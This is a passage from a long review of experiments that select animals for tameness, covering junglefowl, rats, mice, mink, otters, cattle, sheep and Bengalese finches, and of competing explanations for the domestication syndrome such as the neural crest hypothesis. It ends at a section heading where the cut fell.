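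The evidence best supports the claim that tame animals use the same abilities differently. If that is right, tame animals should differ from their relatives mainly when a person is involved, and they did with both the toys and the calls. The unselected kits' success with the pointing hand also fits. But a difference in inclination can become a difference in skill over a lifetime. A dog that always gets its owner to open the door has little reason to learn how the latch works, and after a few years it may be worse at opening latches than an animal that had to manage alone.

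## Do other animals selected for tameness show the same side effects?

The fox experiment has only one tame line, so chance could have produced many of its results. Experiments in other species can serve as repeats. If chance alone determined whether a tame line had more or less of some trait than its comparison line, the difference would go the way Belyaev expected half the time in one species, but in all of three species only one time in eight. This reasoning works only if someone named the trait and direction beforehand, and it misleads if researchers publish only the species that agree.

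### Red junglefowl bred for low fear

Nobody had domesticated foxes before the fur farms, so there is no long-domesticated fox to compare with Belyaev's. *Selection for tameness alters play-like behaviour in red junglefowl* (Oscarsson, Gjøen and Jensen, 2025) calls this a major shortcoming of his work. Their group at Linköping University in Sweden uses junglefowl because it can compare any side effect with ordinary chickens, which are domesticated junglefowl.

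The founding red junglefowl came from two zoo populations. *Selection for Tameness in Red Junglefowl Recapitulates Genetic Loci* (Guerrero‐Bosagna, Pértille and colleagues, 2025) traces one to Copenhagen Zoo and the other to a research station at Götala. The researchers crossed the populations for two generations to mix their genes, then bred the most and least fearful birds as separate lines. Zoo birds are probably somewhat used to people, so this experiment, like the one with foxes, did not start from wild animals.

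Each bird takes the fear test at 12 weeks old, alone in a dark arena three metres long. A person walks in and stands still for a minute before the lights come on. For the next three minutes, the person scores the bird's fear every ten seconds from 1 (least fearful) to 5. They move closer after the first minute and again after the second, and finally try to touch the bird. The bird's fear score is the average of these ratings. Having the same person approach and score the bird makes the test quick to run, but scores may differ between observers.

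Oscarsson and colleagues list the side effects their group had found earlier. Low-fear chicks are heavier at hatching, grow faster and tend to have a weaker hormonal stress response. Adult low-fear birds have smaller brains for their body weight, but a larger cerebellum, the part of the brain that helps coordinate movement.

The smaller relative brain is weak evidence, because the same birds have heavier bodies. Guerrero-Bosagna and colleagues describe how misleading relative brain size can be. White Leghorns, a domestic laying breed, have smaller brains for their weight than junglefowl. But when researchers crossed the two, they found that the variants for larger brains came from the Leghorns, whose huge bodies had hidden the effect. Body weight is a less likely explanation for the larger cerebellum, because we wouldn't expect extra weight alone to enlarge one part of the brain while the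 whole brain gets smaller relative to the body.

### Tamer chicks play more but spar less

Oscarsson and colleagues studied play in the 13th and 14th generations, with 38 chicks from the low-fear line and 75 from the high-fear line. They put the chicks in groups of three or four into a roomy arena with hay, a perch and a hanging chain for half an hour, on 15 days between the ages of 6 and 53 days. An experimenter, hidden from the chicks, put a rubber worm through a hatch after 10 minutes and a box of live mealworms after 20 minutes. One observer counted, for every 15 seconds of video, how many chicks did each of 14 things, such as running, flapping, chasing the worm or sparring.

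The researchers based their predictions on their earlier comparison of Leghorn chicks with junglefowl. If tameness had caused the differences they found then, low-fear chicks should play more overall and more with objects, but run about less and spar less.

| Kind of play | Expected in low-fear chicks | Found |
|---|---|---|
| All play | More | More |
| With objects | More | More |
| Running, flapping and spinning | Less | More |
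| Sparring | Less | Less |

The researchers take the result as strong support for the idea that reduced fear drives many of the changes in domestic animals. But part of the low-fear chicks' extra "play" may simply be low fear in a new place. The chicks had just been moved in the dark to a strange box, where a calmer chick should recover sooner and be quicker to peck an unfamiliar rubber worm. That would also explain why the low-fear chicks ran about more, contrary to the prediction.

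Low fear explains the sparring less well, because the more fearful chicks sparred more. That makes sparring the more interesting side effect, but it may not carry over to other species. Oscarsson and colleagues note that domestic rats engage in more social play than wild rats, the opposite of what they found in chickens. They suggest that sparring teaches junglefowl to compete, which may matter less for rats.

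Oscarsson and colleagues believe theirs is the first study in any species of how selection for tameness affects play. The fox researchers had already described tame foxes as playing into adulthood, but they had not run a similar test. More play in general may therefore be a recurring side effect, at least in the two species studied so far.

### Do the genes for fear and brain size lie together?

The 2025 mapping study used the same cross between high-fear and low-fear junglefowl in which earlier work had found a link between low fear and greater weight. Guerrero-Bosagna and colleagues had fear scores for about 160 birds from the second and third generations of the cross. They weighed four parts of the birds' brains at 32 weeks and read each bird's DNA at 10,621 positions. They looked for places in the DNA where birds with different variants also differed in fear or brain size.

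They found 14 places in the genome, or loci, associated with fear of humans. Only two passed the stricter threshold, which allows 5 per cent of such findings to be false on average. The other 12 passed a looser threshold of 10 per cent. They also found 31 loci associated with the size of the brain and its parts. Many of these overlapped with each other, since a larger cerebrum also makes a larger brain. In eight clusters, a fear locus lay close to at least one brain locus.

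The paper does not report how many clusters to expect by chance, but the number can be estimated roughly. The brain loci occupy at most about 17 separate regions. If "close" means within two million DNA letters, those regions and their surroundings cover about 75 million letters, or 7 per cent of a genome of slightly over a billion. Chance alone would put about one of the 14 fear loci there, but seven are there. (In the eighth cluster, the two loci are about four million letters apart.) So the clustering looks real, provided that the loci themselves are real.

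Some of these clusters may not be real. The paper estimates that six of the eight fear loci in them each explain less than 2 per cent of the variation in fear. All the measurements also come from the same birds, which descend from only eight grandparents or great-grandparents. If a few birds share an unusual stretch of DNA and happen to be both nervous and large-brained, the analysis will find a false fear locus and a false brain locus in the same place.

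Another reason for caution is that neither brain size nor the size of any brain part predicted how much a bird feared humans. Cerebellum size explained 3 per cent of the variation in one measure from a test with flashing lights, and the researchers call its links to behaviour in an open arena only suggestive. The same genes can affect both fear and brain size without producing a correlation if some variants that reduce fear go with a larger brain and others with a smaller one. But the theory requires selection for tameness to push brain size in a consistent direction, and variants with opposing effects would not do that.

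Guerrero-Bosagna and colleagues note that the study also cannot show whether one gene affects both traits or neighbouring genes affect one each. They add that earlier chicken crosses, which had more generations of recombination, pointed to neighbouring genes more often than to shared ones. The difference hardly matters to a chicken breeder at first, but if most of the side effects in chickens come from neighbouring genes, there is little reason to expect them in mammals.

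The same paper examined chemical tags on the DNA in the cocks' sperm, which can influence how active genes are. In the fifth generation, the high-fear line differed from the founders in 133 regions, 100 of which had more tags in the high-fear birds. The low-fear line differed from the founders in 77 regions, 54 of which had more tags in the low-fear birds. Since tags increased in both lines, selection for low fear cannot be the general cause. The comparison is limited by the small samples, with seven high-fear and 11 low-fear males, and by the founders having lived several generations earlier.

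### Rats bred for tameness and for aggression

Novosibirsk geneticists have bred grey rats since 1972, one line for tameness and one for aggression towards people. They choose parents by how each rat reacts to an approaching hand. *Facial shape differences between rats selected for tame and aggressive behaviors* (Singh, Albert and colleagues, 2017) reports that a daughter colony of each line moved to Leipzig in 2005, after 64 generations. The Novosibirsk lines have since passed 90 generations, according to *Differentially Expressed Genes and Molecular Susceptibility to Human Age-Related Diseases*.

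The aggressive rats attack the hand or try to escape. The tame ones tolerate handling, and some explore the hand, so they show passive tameness and sometimes active tameness. Swapping newborns between mothers of the two lines made little difference to how the pups behaved as adults, which suggests that the difference in behavior is inherited. The lines also differ in hormones and neurotransmitters, but researchers usually compare them only with each other, not with unselected rats.

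Singh and colleagues mention that some tame rats have coat colours that the aggressive rats lack, a comparison missing from the fox literature. Trut considered a rival explanation, that strong selection of any kind could produce spots. If so, the aggressive rats should have become spotted too. They did not, but this is only weak evidence against the explanation, because a variant that spreads by chance in just one of two lines will end up in the tame one half the time.

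### White spots without tameness

Crossing the lines gives a much better test. Albert, Carlborg and colleagues (2009), in *Genetic architecture of tameness in a rat model of animal domestication*, crossed tame rats with aggressive ones and bred the offspring with one another, producing 700 grandchildren in which the genes of the two lines were mixed. They found two places on the chromosomes that clearly influenced tameness, and three more that seemed to act in combination with others.

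They also found places in the genome that influence white spotting, and these were not linked to the ones for tameness. *The taming of the neural crest* concludes that, at least in these strains, there is no evidence that the same places cause both. Within two generations, the traits were no longer inherited together. They had seemed connected because the tame line had become spotted as well as tame.

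The result rules out a strong connection between white spots and tameness, but not a weak one. If a quarter of the 700 rats had white spots, a direct comparison of spotted and unspotted rats would have had about a four in five chance of detecting a difference in tameness of 0.24 standard deviations. In the foxes, an effect of less than 0.05 standard deviations would have been enough to spread the white patches over 35 generations. A spotting gene could therefore make rats very slightly tamer without this cross revealing it. Still, this is the only experiment that has tested Belyaev's best-known side effect in this way, and it did not support his explanation.

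### Faces and brains in the two rat lines

Singh and colleagues scanned the skulls of 33 tame and 22 aggressive rats from the Leipzig colonies and marked the same 48 points on each. The tame and aggressive rats separated clearly along the main axis of shape variation, which accounted for 26 per cent of the total. Tame rats had slightly wider and flatter faces, and their snouts were lower and set further back. These differences remained after the researchers corrected for size.

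The researchers had also expected tame males to become smaller and more like females, as Trut had reported for her foxes. Instead, the tame males had the largest skulls of the four groups. In both lines, males were larger than females but did not differ from them in shape.

Singh and colleagues suggest that the facial changes might be a side effect of selection for tameness, and point out that they resemble those in the tame foxes. That resemblance is now much weaker evidence. Kistner's group measured fox skulls in 2021 and found that the tame and unselected foxes hardly differed, so the foxes may never have had these changes. Singh and colleagues also had no unselected rats for comparison. Any two lines kept apart for more than 60 generations will probably differ somewhere in 48 points on the face, and comparing a single pair of lines cannot show whether temperament contributed to the difference.

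If tameness regularly worked through the same genes, tame rats and domestic animals should show similar changes in gene activity. *A Comparison of Brain Gene Expression Levels in Domesticated and Wild Animals* looked for this in the brain. At a threshold that allows about one in ten findings to be false, 28 genes differed in activity between tame and aggressive rats. Only one of them also differed between domestic and wild rabbits. For 209 genes whose activity differs in domestic dogs, pigs or rabbits, the direction of change matched that in tame rats slightly more often than expected, but not significantly so. Researchers have so far found no sign of a shared mechanism in adult brains, but one could still exist, because the genes that matter may act in the embryo and become inactive in adults.

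### Mice, in the laboratory and in a free population

The Japanese experiment that bred mice for touching a human hand is the best designed of these, with two selected lines and two unselected ones. But it provides the least evidence about Belyaev's list of side effects, because the researchers wanted to understand tameness itself. Counting white patches in all four lines would cost little and be more informative than another count in foxes.

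*A longitudinal study of phenotypic changes in early domestication of house mice* followed mice that nobody had selectively bred. They were free to leave, and researchers regularly caught and handled those that stayed. Within a few generations, white patches became more common in adults, and young mice became smaller, with heads that were shorter even relative to their body size.

The researchers suggest that mice afraid of people moved away and the more tolerant ones stayed and bred. This explanation requires tolerance of people to be heritable in this population and to have increased, and they offer both as hypotheses. They acknowledge that they cannot exclude other causes. Chance, newcomers from outside, or a change in food or crowding could also have produced the same changes. The study is useful mainly because it shows that white patches can spread without a breeder selecting for tameness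 or attractive coats.

### Mink and otters

National Geographic reports that Belyaev's team repeated the experiment in mink as well as rats. White patches and new coat colours appeared in the Novosibirsk mink too. Mink are a poor species for testing whether selection for tameness causes such changes, because fur farmers have long bred from animals with unusual colours. As with the foxes from Prince Edward Island, the variants may already have been present in the stock. Guerrero-Bosagna and colleagues list mink among the species that show some, but not all, of the expected side effects.

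Breeding calmer mink might reduce their stress on farms, but this benefit is uncertain. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* lists a fearful temperament as one cause of the stress that farmed mink suffer when people handle them. It says researchers still need to find out whether selecting for less fearful and less aggressive animals, along with gentler handling, would reduce that stress substantially.

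Trapezov, Trapezova and Semenova report in *An Experiment on River Otter (Lutra lutra Linnaeus 1758) Domestication* that Belyaev's institute obtained a caged population of otters. They call selection for resistance to stress the crucial factor, and say that selection favoured an increase in otters that show no fear of people. The usual story is that the otters would not breed and Belyaev gave up, but work at the institute evidently went on without him. He died in 1985, and Trut wrote in 1999 that the 50 otters, of which eight bred, had been caught "during recent years".

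An otter population like this could hardly show whether tameness has side effects. If eight wild otters are its only founders, they carry 16 copies of each gene between them, so a variant present in a single copy starts at 6.25 per cent. In the foxes, the variant for white patches would have had to rise from 0.5 per cent to a similar frequency over 35 generations. The otters could start at that frequency just because one founder happened to be spotted.

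### Cattle and sheep

Cattle farmers select for docility, which means staying calm when restrained or moved, whether or not the animal likes people. Many score the animal while it stands in a chute, a narrow stall that holds it still. On a six-point scale common in North America, an animal that stands quietly gets a 1 and one that attacks gets a 6. Others measure how fast the animal leaves when the gate opens. Timing is less subjective than scoring, but lameness also makes an animal leave slowly.

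Estimates of heritability vary with the breed, the animal's age and the test, and many lie between 0.1 and 0.4. That is enough for steady progress. Docile cattle also tend to grow somewhat faster and to give more tender meat, and the estimated genetic correlations are mostly favourable but modest. To see what a modest correlation does, suppose that docility and growth each have a heritability of 0.3 and that their genetic correlation is 0.2. With a selection intensity of 1, a generation of selection for docility changes growth by

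$$CR = 1 \times \sqrt{0.3} \times \sqrt{0.3} \times 0.2 = 0.06$$

standard deviations. Selecting for growth directly would have gained five times as much. A farmer would not notice the side effect in one generation, but might after ten.

Calmness itself could explain why calm cattle have better meat, without any gene that acts on muscle, just as calmness may bring foxes into season earlier. Frightened cattle use up the sugar stored in their muscles before slaughter, and their meat can turn out dark and tough. A breeder who selects calm cattle gets better meat whether the cause is calmness or a gene. Better handling would improve the meat of nervous cattle if fear is the cause, but it could not undo the effect of a gene on muscle.

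Farmers have reason to worry that breeding cattle for docility could make cows less protective of their calves. A cow that charges anyone who comes near her newborn is considered bad-tempered, but she may also drive off predators. Breeding for docility will weaken this protectiveness if the same genes make her hard to handle in the chute, but not if her aggression appears only around calving and has its own genetic causes. Breeders can't tell which is true from chute scores, because cows are scored without their calves.

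Researchers in Western Australia have bred separate lines of calm and nervous Merino sheep since about 1990, using two tests. In one, a person stands between the sheep and the rest of its flock. In the other, the sheep waits alone in a closed box while an instrument records how much it moves. Because no person is near the sheep in the box, the calm line has been selected for tolerating isolation as well as people. In some studies calm ewes cared for their lambs better, but this did not consistently mean that more lambs survived. The sheep at least show that calm animals need not be worse mothers, which is the worry about docile cows.

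Farm animals also change for reasons unrelated to temperament. The 2025 opinion on fur animals attributes bent feet in Arctic foxes partly to selection for production traits such as fast growth. It also warns against breeding mink for very large litters, which leave the mother hungry. An observer who found bent feet in calm foxes could easily mistake them for a side effect of selecting for tameness.

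### Which side effects recur?

In the table, "no data" means that these experiments do not provide the comparison. For junglefowl and rats, "changed" mostly means that the tame line differs from the line bred for the opposite behaviour, and either line may have changed.

| Species | Stress response | Brain size or structure | Coat colour | Skull | Reproduction | Social behaviour with own species | Tame lines |
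|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foxes | Changed | Changed, as in the aggressive line | Changed | Almost unchanged | Changed | Calls unchanged | One |
| Junglefowl | Changed slightly | Changed | No data | No data | Changed | Changed | One |
| Rats | Changed | No data | Changed | Changed | No data | No data | One |
| Mink | No data | No data | Changed | No data | No data | No data | No data |
| Mice bred for touching a hand | No data | No data | No data | No data | No data | No data | Two |

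A calmer stress response is the most consistent side effect. It appears in foxes, rats and, more weakly, junglefowl, as Belyaev expected. By chance alone, all three species would change in the expected direction one time in eight, and the large drop in the foxes' stress response makes chance an even less likely explanation. But the breeders selected for nearly the same trait, so almost any theory of tameness would predict this result.

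White patches come next, with increases in foxes, rats, mink and the free-living mice. This pattern suggests a link with tameness, but researchers have looked for a genetic link between spots and temper only in the rat cross, and they found none. Captivity alone may explain the pattern. White patches make a wild animal easier for predators to see but do no harm in a cage, so variants that natural selection used to remove can become more common by chance. If that is the cause, spots should appear in captive lines of any temperament. The aggressive rats don't have them, which is a single piece of evidence against this explanation.

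Body and brain size do not change consistently. Low-fear junglefowl are heavier, tame foxes may be slightly longer, and the tame male rats have the largest skulls, but the free-living mice became smaller. Junglefowl brains became smaller relative to body size, while tame foxes gained grey matter. Trut found that male and female skulls differed less in tame foxes, but this did not recur in rats.

The evidence on reproduction comes from only two species, but it is stronger than that suggests. A captive line should become more fertile even without selection for tameness, because animals that breed well in captivity leave more young. But both junglefowl lines lived under the same conditions, and their reproduction still diverged within five generations. The remaining explanations are chance, since there is only one line of each kind, or an effect of stress on breeding like the one suggested for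 the foxes.

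## Is there a shared domestication syndrome, and what could produce it?

Experiments on tameness cover only a few species, and most have run for a few dozen generations. Dogs, pigs and chickens have lived with people for thousands of years, so biologists also compare long-domesticated animals with their wild relatives. They disagree about which traits to compare. Lord and colleagues looked at ten publications on the domestication syndrome and found no trait that appears in all ten. Coat colour appears in eight, and brain size and jaw length in seven each. These counts show how often biologists mention a trait, not how many species have it.

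Wilkins, Wrangham and Fitch (2014), in *The “Domestication Syndrome” in Mammals*, list the species for each trait:

| Trait | Number of mammals listed |
|---|---|
| Docility | All domesticated species |
| White or brown patches | 18 |
| Smaller brain | 17 |
| Floppy ears | 8 |
| Shorter muzzle | 8 |
| More frequent breeding cycles | 8 |
| Smaller ears | 7 |
| Juvenile behaviour in adults | 4 |
| Smaller teeth | 3 |
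| Curly tail | 3 |

Dogs appear in every row, including those for floppy ears and small ears, because a trait counts even if only some breeds have it. Bonobos and guanacos are also listed, although both are wild animals. A species missing from a row may lack the trait, or nobody may have checked. Patchy coats and smaller brains are clearly widespread, but the evidence for smaller teeth and curly tails comes from three species each.

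Johnsson, Henriksen and Wright (2021), in *The neural crest cell hypothesis*, would keep only tameness, body size, brain size and colour, the core they had defended against Lord's criticism. Even these traits change differently across species. According to Wilkins and colleagues, the brain is about 35 per cent smaller in domestic pigs than in wild boar of the same size, 20 per cent smaller in mink and 16 per cent smaller in horses. It is only 2 per cent smaller in tame foxes and no smaller in laboratory mice. In birds, Johnsson and colleagues give reductions from 7 per cent in pigeons to 35 per cent in turkeys.

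The two groups also disagree about which part of the brain shrank most. Wilkins's group writes that the forebrain did, but Johnsson's group writes that in pigs, llamas and alpacas the main part of the forebrain grew relative to the rest of the brain. Many domestic species also have a differently shaped skull from their wild relatives, but the shape has not changed in the same way in all of them.

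### Early traits and breed traits

Biologists separate domestication traits, which arose when people first began to keep a species, from improvement traits, which people later selected on purpose, often in a few breeds. A bulldog's short face is an improvement trait that breeders chose long after dogs were domesticated, so it is poor evidence about the first dogs. Darwin made a similar distinction between unconscious selection, in which people changed their animals without intending to, and methodical selection, in which they bred for a particular result.

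Only the early, unintended changes need a general explanation. If breeders selected for floppy ears in dogs because they liked them, that preference explains the ears. Gleeson and Wilson would therefore remove breed-specific traits from the syndrome. They proposed one of the explanations below in *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome*.

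The two kinds of trait are hard to tell apart in living animals, because even a trait that nearly every breed shares may not be early. In chickens, two of the strongest signs of selection in the DNA are at a gene for skin colour and at the gene for the thyroid-stimulating hormone receptor. Johnsson and colleagues point out that, according to ancient DNA, selection on both came much later than domestication. Old bones can help to date changes in jaws and teeth, but not in ears or coats, which rarely survive.

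### Gentler living and calmer hormones

Darwin mainly suggested that better food and easier living conditions altered domestic animals. If these conditions produce the traits afresh in each generation, the traits should disappear when animals go wild again. Wilkins and colleagues reject this explanation because some feral animals still have small brains after as many as 40 generations. But feral mink regained larger brains, so the answer may depend on the species.

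Belyaev called his explanation destabilising selection. Hormones influence which genes are active in the embryo, and a calmer mother's pups are exposed to different hormone levels as they develop. Gene variants that previously had no visible effect may then have one. Belyaev thought the altered gene activity could at first pass from parent to offspring without any change in the DNA sequence, and that lasting genetic changes would follow.

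His best evidence was Star, the gene for white spotting that seemed to switch on and off in the foxes. Wilkins and colleagues still consider it the most convincing evidence that inherited switching of this kind contributes to the syndrome. But incomplete penetrance, in which some animals carry a gene without showing its trait, could explain much of the apparent switching. *Molecules, Mechanisms, and Disorders of Self-Domestication*, a 2020 review, concludes that inherited changes in gene activity cannot explain the syndrome.

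Belyaev's idea about the mother's hormones is easier to test. If he was right, pups from the same genetic parents should have more white spots when a tame vixen carries them than when an aggressive one does. The 1981 finding about tame mothers can't separate the effects of their hormones from those of their genes, but researchers could do so by transferring embryos and scoring the pups' coats as well as their behaviour.

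Trut and her colleagues later suggested that all the traits depend on one network of genes, and that changes in a few genes near the top affect everything below. Wilkins and colleagues doubt this for two reasons. The network would have to be larger than any that biologists have described, and damage to such influential genes should kill many embryos. Tame foxes lose somewhat more pups before birth than ordinary farm foxes, but fewer than one would expect from such damage.

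### Slower development and the thyroid

Other explanations involve the timing of development. An animal that develops more slowly may keep some juvenile features as an adult, which biologists call neoteny. Pups are playful, short-faced and unafraid of strangers, and many have floppy ears, so neoteny appears to explain several traits at once.

Delayed development explains the behaviour well, because tame fox pups have longer to get used to people before they become fearful. Wilkins and colleagues put this period at three or four months, well above the figure from Kukekova's group. They report a similar contrast between wolves, which have about six weeks, and dogs, which have four to ten months. The delay alone doesn't make an animal tame, because dogs that meet no people during this period remain fearful for life.

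Neoteny explains the body less well. Wild pups are not born with white patches, so white patches in adults are not a retained juvenile trait. If slower growth had shaped the skulls of domestic animals, their skull growth should differ from that of their wild relatives in a similar way across species. Johnsson and colleagues cite two comparisons of skull growth across domestic mammals, and neither found a pattern shared by all of them.

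The zoologist Susan Crockford proposed that thyroid hormones control the timing. These hormones influence growth, metabolism and the breeding season, so a change in the amount or rhythm of their release could alter many traits together. If so, domestic animals should differ consistently from wild ones in their thyroid hormones. The chicken gene for the thyroid-stimulating hormone receptor once looked like good evidence for this, but selection on it happened too late to explain how chickens first became domestic.

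### Fewer neural crest cells

The neural crest hypothesis has received the most attention since Wilkins, Wrangham and Fitch published it in 2014. Early in development, a sheet of tissue along the embryo's back folds into a tube that becomes the brain and spinal cord. Neural crest cells form along the top edge of this tube, then migrate through the body. They form pigment cells, much of the face, the inner part of the teeth, some of the cartilage in the ears, and the adrenal medulla, the adrenaline-releasing core of the adrenal gland.

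Wilkins and colleagues propose the following sequence. Animals vary in many genes that influence neural crest cells. Some have variants that cause slightly fewer of these cells to form, slow their migration or make them divide less after they arrive. These animals are less fearful because their adrenal glands are smaller and less active. People choose them for breeding, and over generations the supply of neural crest cells falls. Other tissues that need the cells then receive too few, although nobody selected for that.

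White patches fit this sequence best. Pigment cells start near the embryo's back and travel farthest to reach the paws, the belly and the tip of the tail, where white patches often appear. If fewer cells set out, or they move too slowly, those places may get none. In foxes with the Star variant, the pigment cells do arrive late. Fewer cells in the face would make the jaws and teeth smaller, and less cartilage would make the ears droop.

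Researchers have also produced some of these effects in mice. Mice with one altered copy of the neural crest gene *Pax3* have a white splotch on the belly. When geneticists crossed them with another species of mouse and then back to the original strain, some descendants also had shorter muzzles. So one variant can affect both coat and face, but how much depends on the animal's other genes. People with rare disorders of the neural crest may likewise have pale patches, small jaws or misshapen ears. No single disorder produces the whole syndrome, as Wilkins's group would expect if domestication involves small changes in dozens of genes.

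The speed of the fox experiment also suggests that the variants existed before selection began. Wilkins's group puts the chance of a new mutation at about one in a million per gene per generation. At that rate, a population the size of the founding one would produce a new mutation in any given gene about once every 4,000 generations.

The weakest step is the link from neural crest cells to tameness. The corticosteroids that fell in the tame foxes come from the adrenal cortex, but within the adrenal gland, neural crest cells form only the medulla. Wilkins and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the cells influence the cortex as it develops. Consistent with this, they report that tame foxes have smaller adrenal glands even before birth. But tame foxes also have less ACTH, the pituitary hormone that stimulates the cortex and keeps it from shrinking, so the change may have started in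 the brain or the pituitary.

The hypothesis also has to explain smaller brains indirectly, because neural crest cells do not become brain cells. When researchers removed the head's crest cells from chick embryos, much of the forebrain failed to develop, because these cells normally help provide a signal that keeps young brain cells alive. Wilkins's group suggests that a small shortage of crest cells might make the brain slightly smaller. The hypothesis does not directly explain curly tails.

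### Different animals get to breed

Gleeson and Wilson see no need for a common mechanism in the embryo. Their paper proposes that domestication changes which animals reproduce, in similar ways in many species. They describe four pathways:

- Males no longer have to fight one another for mates, so aggression and weapons such as horns become less useful.
- Females can no longer choose freely among males, so traits that attracted them become less useful too.
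- Keepers provide food and keep predators away, so females that breed more often, or outside the old season, can raise more young.
- Captivity puts mothers under stress, so females that cope with it leave more offspring.

On this account, cattle, pigs and chickens can change in similar ways through entirely different genes, because they face similar conditions. Neural crest tissues change often because they form many of the body parts that matter in reproduction, including the jaws, teeth, bones that carry horns, and parts of the pituitary and adrenal glands. Gleeson and Wilson also expect the traits to differ by sex and species. Horns, for example, should shrink in species whose males fight with them.

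Their main example is an experiment on wild grey rats that Helen King and Henry Donaldson described in 1929. Only six of 20 captured females bred, and most of those six failed to suckle their young, so albino rats fostered some of the litters. Over 25 generations, the rats became more fertile than wild ones, and albino, white-patched and short-tailed rats appeared. The rats also lost their fear of people, although the researchers had not tried to tame them.

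The experiment shows that domestication traits can appear without deliberate selection for tameness. Tameness may still have mattered, because the calmest females probably bred best. Selection for coping with captivity may have been nearly the same as selection for low fear. The colony also began with so few mothers that inbreeding and chance could have brought out the new coat colours.

Gleeson and Wilson's explanation works best for differences between wild and farmed animals. It could account for the skull changes that Kistner's group measured in both tame and unselected farm foxes. It can't easily explain why tame foxes have more white patches than unselected ones, because keepers controlled the mating and feeding of both. The patches are also hard to explain because Gleeson and Wilson expect colour to change mainly in species whose males use it to compete for mates. Foxes and rats both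 developed white patches, although their males don't rely on bright colours. Gleeson and Wilson accept that a variant affecting the neural crest may be the cause in such cases.

They also state that the foxes bred for aggression have domestication traits, but don't give the frequencies needed for a comparison with the tame line.

### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | What changes first | What researchers should find if it is right |
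|---|---|---|
| Destabilising selection | Stress hormones | A pregnant female's hormones alter her offspring's coat and body |
| Slower development | Timing of growth | Domestic adults resemble wild juveniles |
| Thyroid hormones | Amount or rhythm of thyroid hormone | Domestic and wild animals differ consistently in these hormones |
| Neural crest | Number or movement of neural crest cells | Domestic embryos have fewer of these cells in the affected tissues, and single gene variants affect several traits |
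| Reproductive disruption | Which animals breed | Similar traits appear without deliberate selection for tameness, and vary with sex and species |

More than one explanation may be right. For example, neural crest cells contribute to the thyroid gland, so a shortage of them could also change thyroid hormones. And if people allowed only calm males to mate, they changed reproduction and selected for tameness at the same time.

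### Spotted dogs and stress hormones

If a shortage of neural crest cells causes both white patches and low stress, dogs with more white should tend to have lower stress hormones. Platzer, Gunter and Feuerbacher (2023), in *Exploring the Domestication Syndrome Hypothesis in Dogs*, tested this in 208 dogs from five American animal shelters. They classified each dog's colouring from photographs and used measurements of cortisol, the main stress hormone in dogs, from urine samples collected in earlier studies. Some dogs had gone on an outing of a few hours, and others had spent a week in a foster home. Cortisol did not differ significantly with coat pattern, shade of dark pigment or amount of white, either in the shelter or away from it.

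The researchers call the study preliminary, and a simple model shows how easily it could have missed a real link. Suppose that differences in the supply of neural crest cells account for a share $s_1$ of the variation in white spotting and a share $s_2$ of the variation in cortisol, and that nothing else connects the two. The size of the correlation between them is then

$$r = \sqrt{s_1 s_2}$$

If both shares are 10 per cent, the correlation is 0.1. With the 203 dogs whose white spotting the researchers could classify, a simple test would detect this correlation only about three times in ten. A reliable test would need nearly 800 dogs. The result therefore counts against a strong link between spots and stress but provides little evidence about a weak one. The rat cross similarly counted against a strong link between spots and tameness.

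### Do the traits go together across dog breeds?

Christina Hansen Wheat and colleagues compared 78 dog breeds in *Morphology does not covary with predicted behavioral correlations of the domestication syndrome in dogs* (2020). They found that breeds with one of three traits (white coats, floppy ears or curly tails) were not more likely to have the others. The traits also did not predict how strongly different behaviours were correlated within a breed.

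This is a problem for any theory in which the same gene variants still produce all the traits. If a variant causes both floppy ears and white patches, breeders who choose floppy ears should get white patches as well. But breeders can also select for other variants, such as one that affects only the ears, and breed standards may require a solid coat. The comparison is better evidence about how people made modern breeds than about how wolves became dogs.

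Parts of the body that breeders can't see might be a fairer test. *The domestication of the larynx* connects the neural crest hypothesis with the voice. Neural crest cells contribute to the cartilage of the larynx, so if dogs have fewer of these cells, their larynxes may differ from those of wolves of the same body size. But people have deliberately selected dogs' voices to some extent, since they have long valued dogs that bark at strangers. Relaxed natural selection could also explain a difference in the larynx, if dogs need to call over long distances less than wolves do.

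Neural crest cells form some of the skull's bones and another embryonic tissue, the mesoderm, forms others, so the two groups can be compared within a single animal. In *Modularity patterns in mammalian domestication*, Laura Wilson and colleagues (2021) compared them in domestic mammals and their wild relatives to test the hypothesis that domestication disturbs the neural crest. If it does, the bones formed by neural crest cells should vary more in shape than the others, and their shapes should be less closely correlated with one another. In 2023, Gleeson and Wilson described the anatomical evidence as equivocal.

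### Bengalese finches

Bird keepers brought wild white-backed munias to Japan about 250 years ago, and their descendants are now called Bengalese finches. Bengalese finches are less aggressive than munias and less afraid of new things, and the order of sounds in their songs varies more. They also have white patches, which appeared after about a century of breeding. Finches can breed within a year, so the patches may have taken a hundred generations to appear, compared with eight to ten in the foxes. The keepers may have selected less strongly for tameness than Belyaev did, but the delay doesn't support the idea that white patches appear quickly whenever animals become calmer.

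*To Tame a Songbird* (Farias-Virgens, Peede and colleagues, 2025) compared the genomes of 11 Bengalese finches and 11 munias, looking for selective sweeps. In a sweep, a useful variant spreads quickly along with the DNA on either side of it, so the animals become unusually alike in that part of the genome. Six regions showed a sweep in the finches but not in the munias. The paper links the selection in finches to genes involved in reward, both in social contact and in feeding. In the munias, it found signals linked to stress and aggression that were weaker or absent in the finches.

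They conclude that captivity relaxed the selection that had kept the birds wary and favoured birds that found company and food more rewarding. This fits active tameness, the motivation to approach, better than a simple loss of fear. It also suggests that the cause lies in brain circuits rather than a general shortage of neural crest cells.

The evidence is still tentative. The researchers built their regions from the highest-scoring 5 per cent of the genome, so they would have found candidates even in birds that nobody had selected. Small captive flocks also lose variation by chance, which can look like a selective sweep. Three of the four regions they defined in munias also showed a signal in the finches, and the researchers say these signals could be false positives in both.

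### Which genes changed in the tame foxes?

By crossing tame and aggressive foxes, geneticists have found one region of the genome that influences several aspects of tame behaviour. Johnsson and colleagues point out that the mapping does not address whether this region also affects coats or skulls. Further work on the region could answer that.

In 2018 Kukekova's group sequenced ten foxes from each of the tame, aggressive and unselected lines. They found 103 regions of the genome where one line had unusually little variation or the lines differed unusually strongly. The gene they singled out, *SorCS1*, helps move receptors to the connections between nerve cells, which suggests a change in how the foxes' brains work. But there was only one line of each kind, so genetic drift must have produced some of the 103 regions.

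In the same year, Wang and colleagues compared tame and aggressive foxes and presented their results as support for the neural crest hypothesis. According to Johnsson and colleagues, this support consists of finding *Wnt3*, *Wnt4* and protocadherin among the genes whose variants had changed in frequency. *Wnt* genes help to build almost every part of the body. Protocadherins have a role in neural crest cells, but they also help to connect nerve cells.

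### Selection near a neural crest gene

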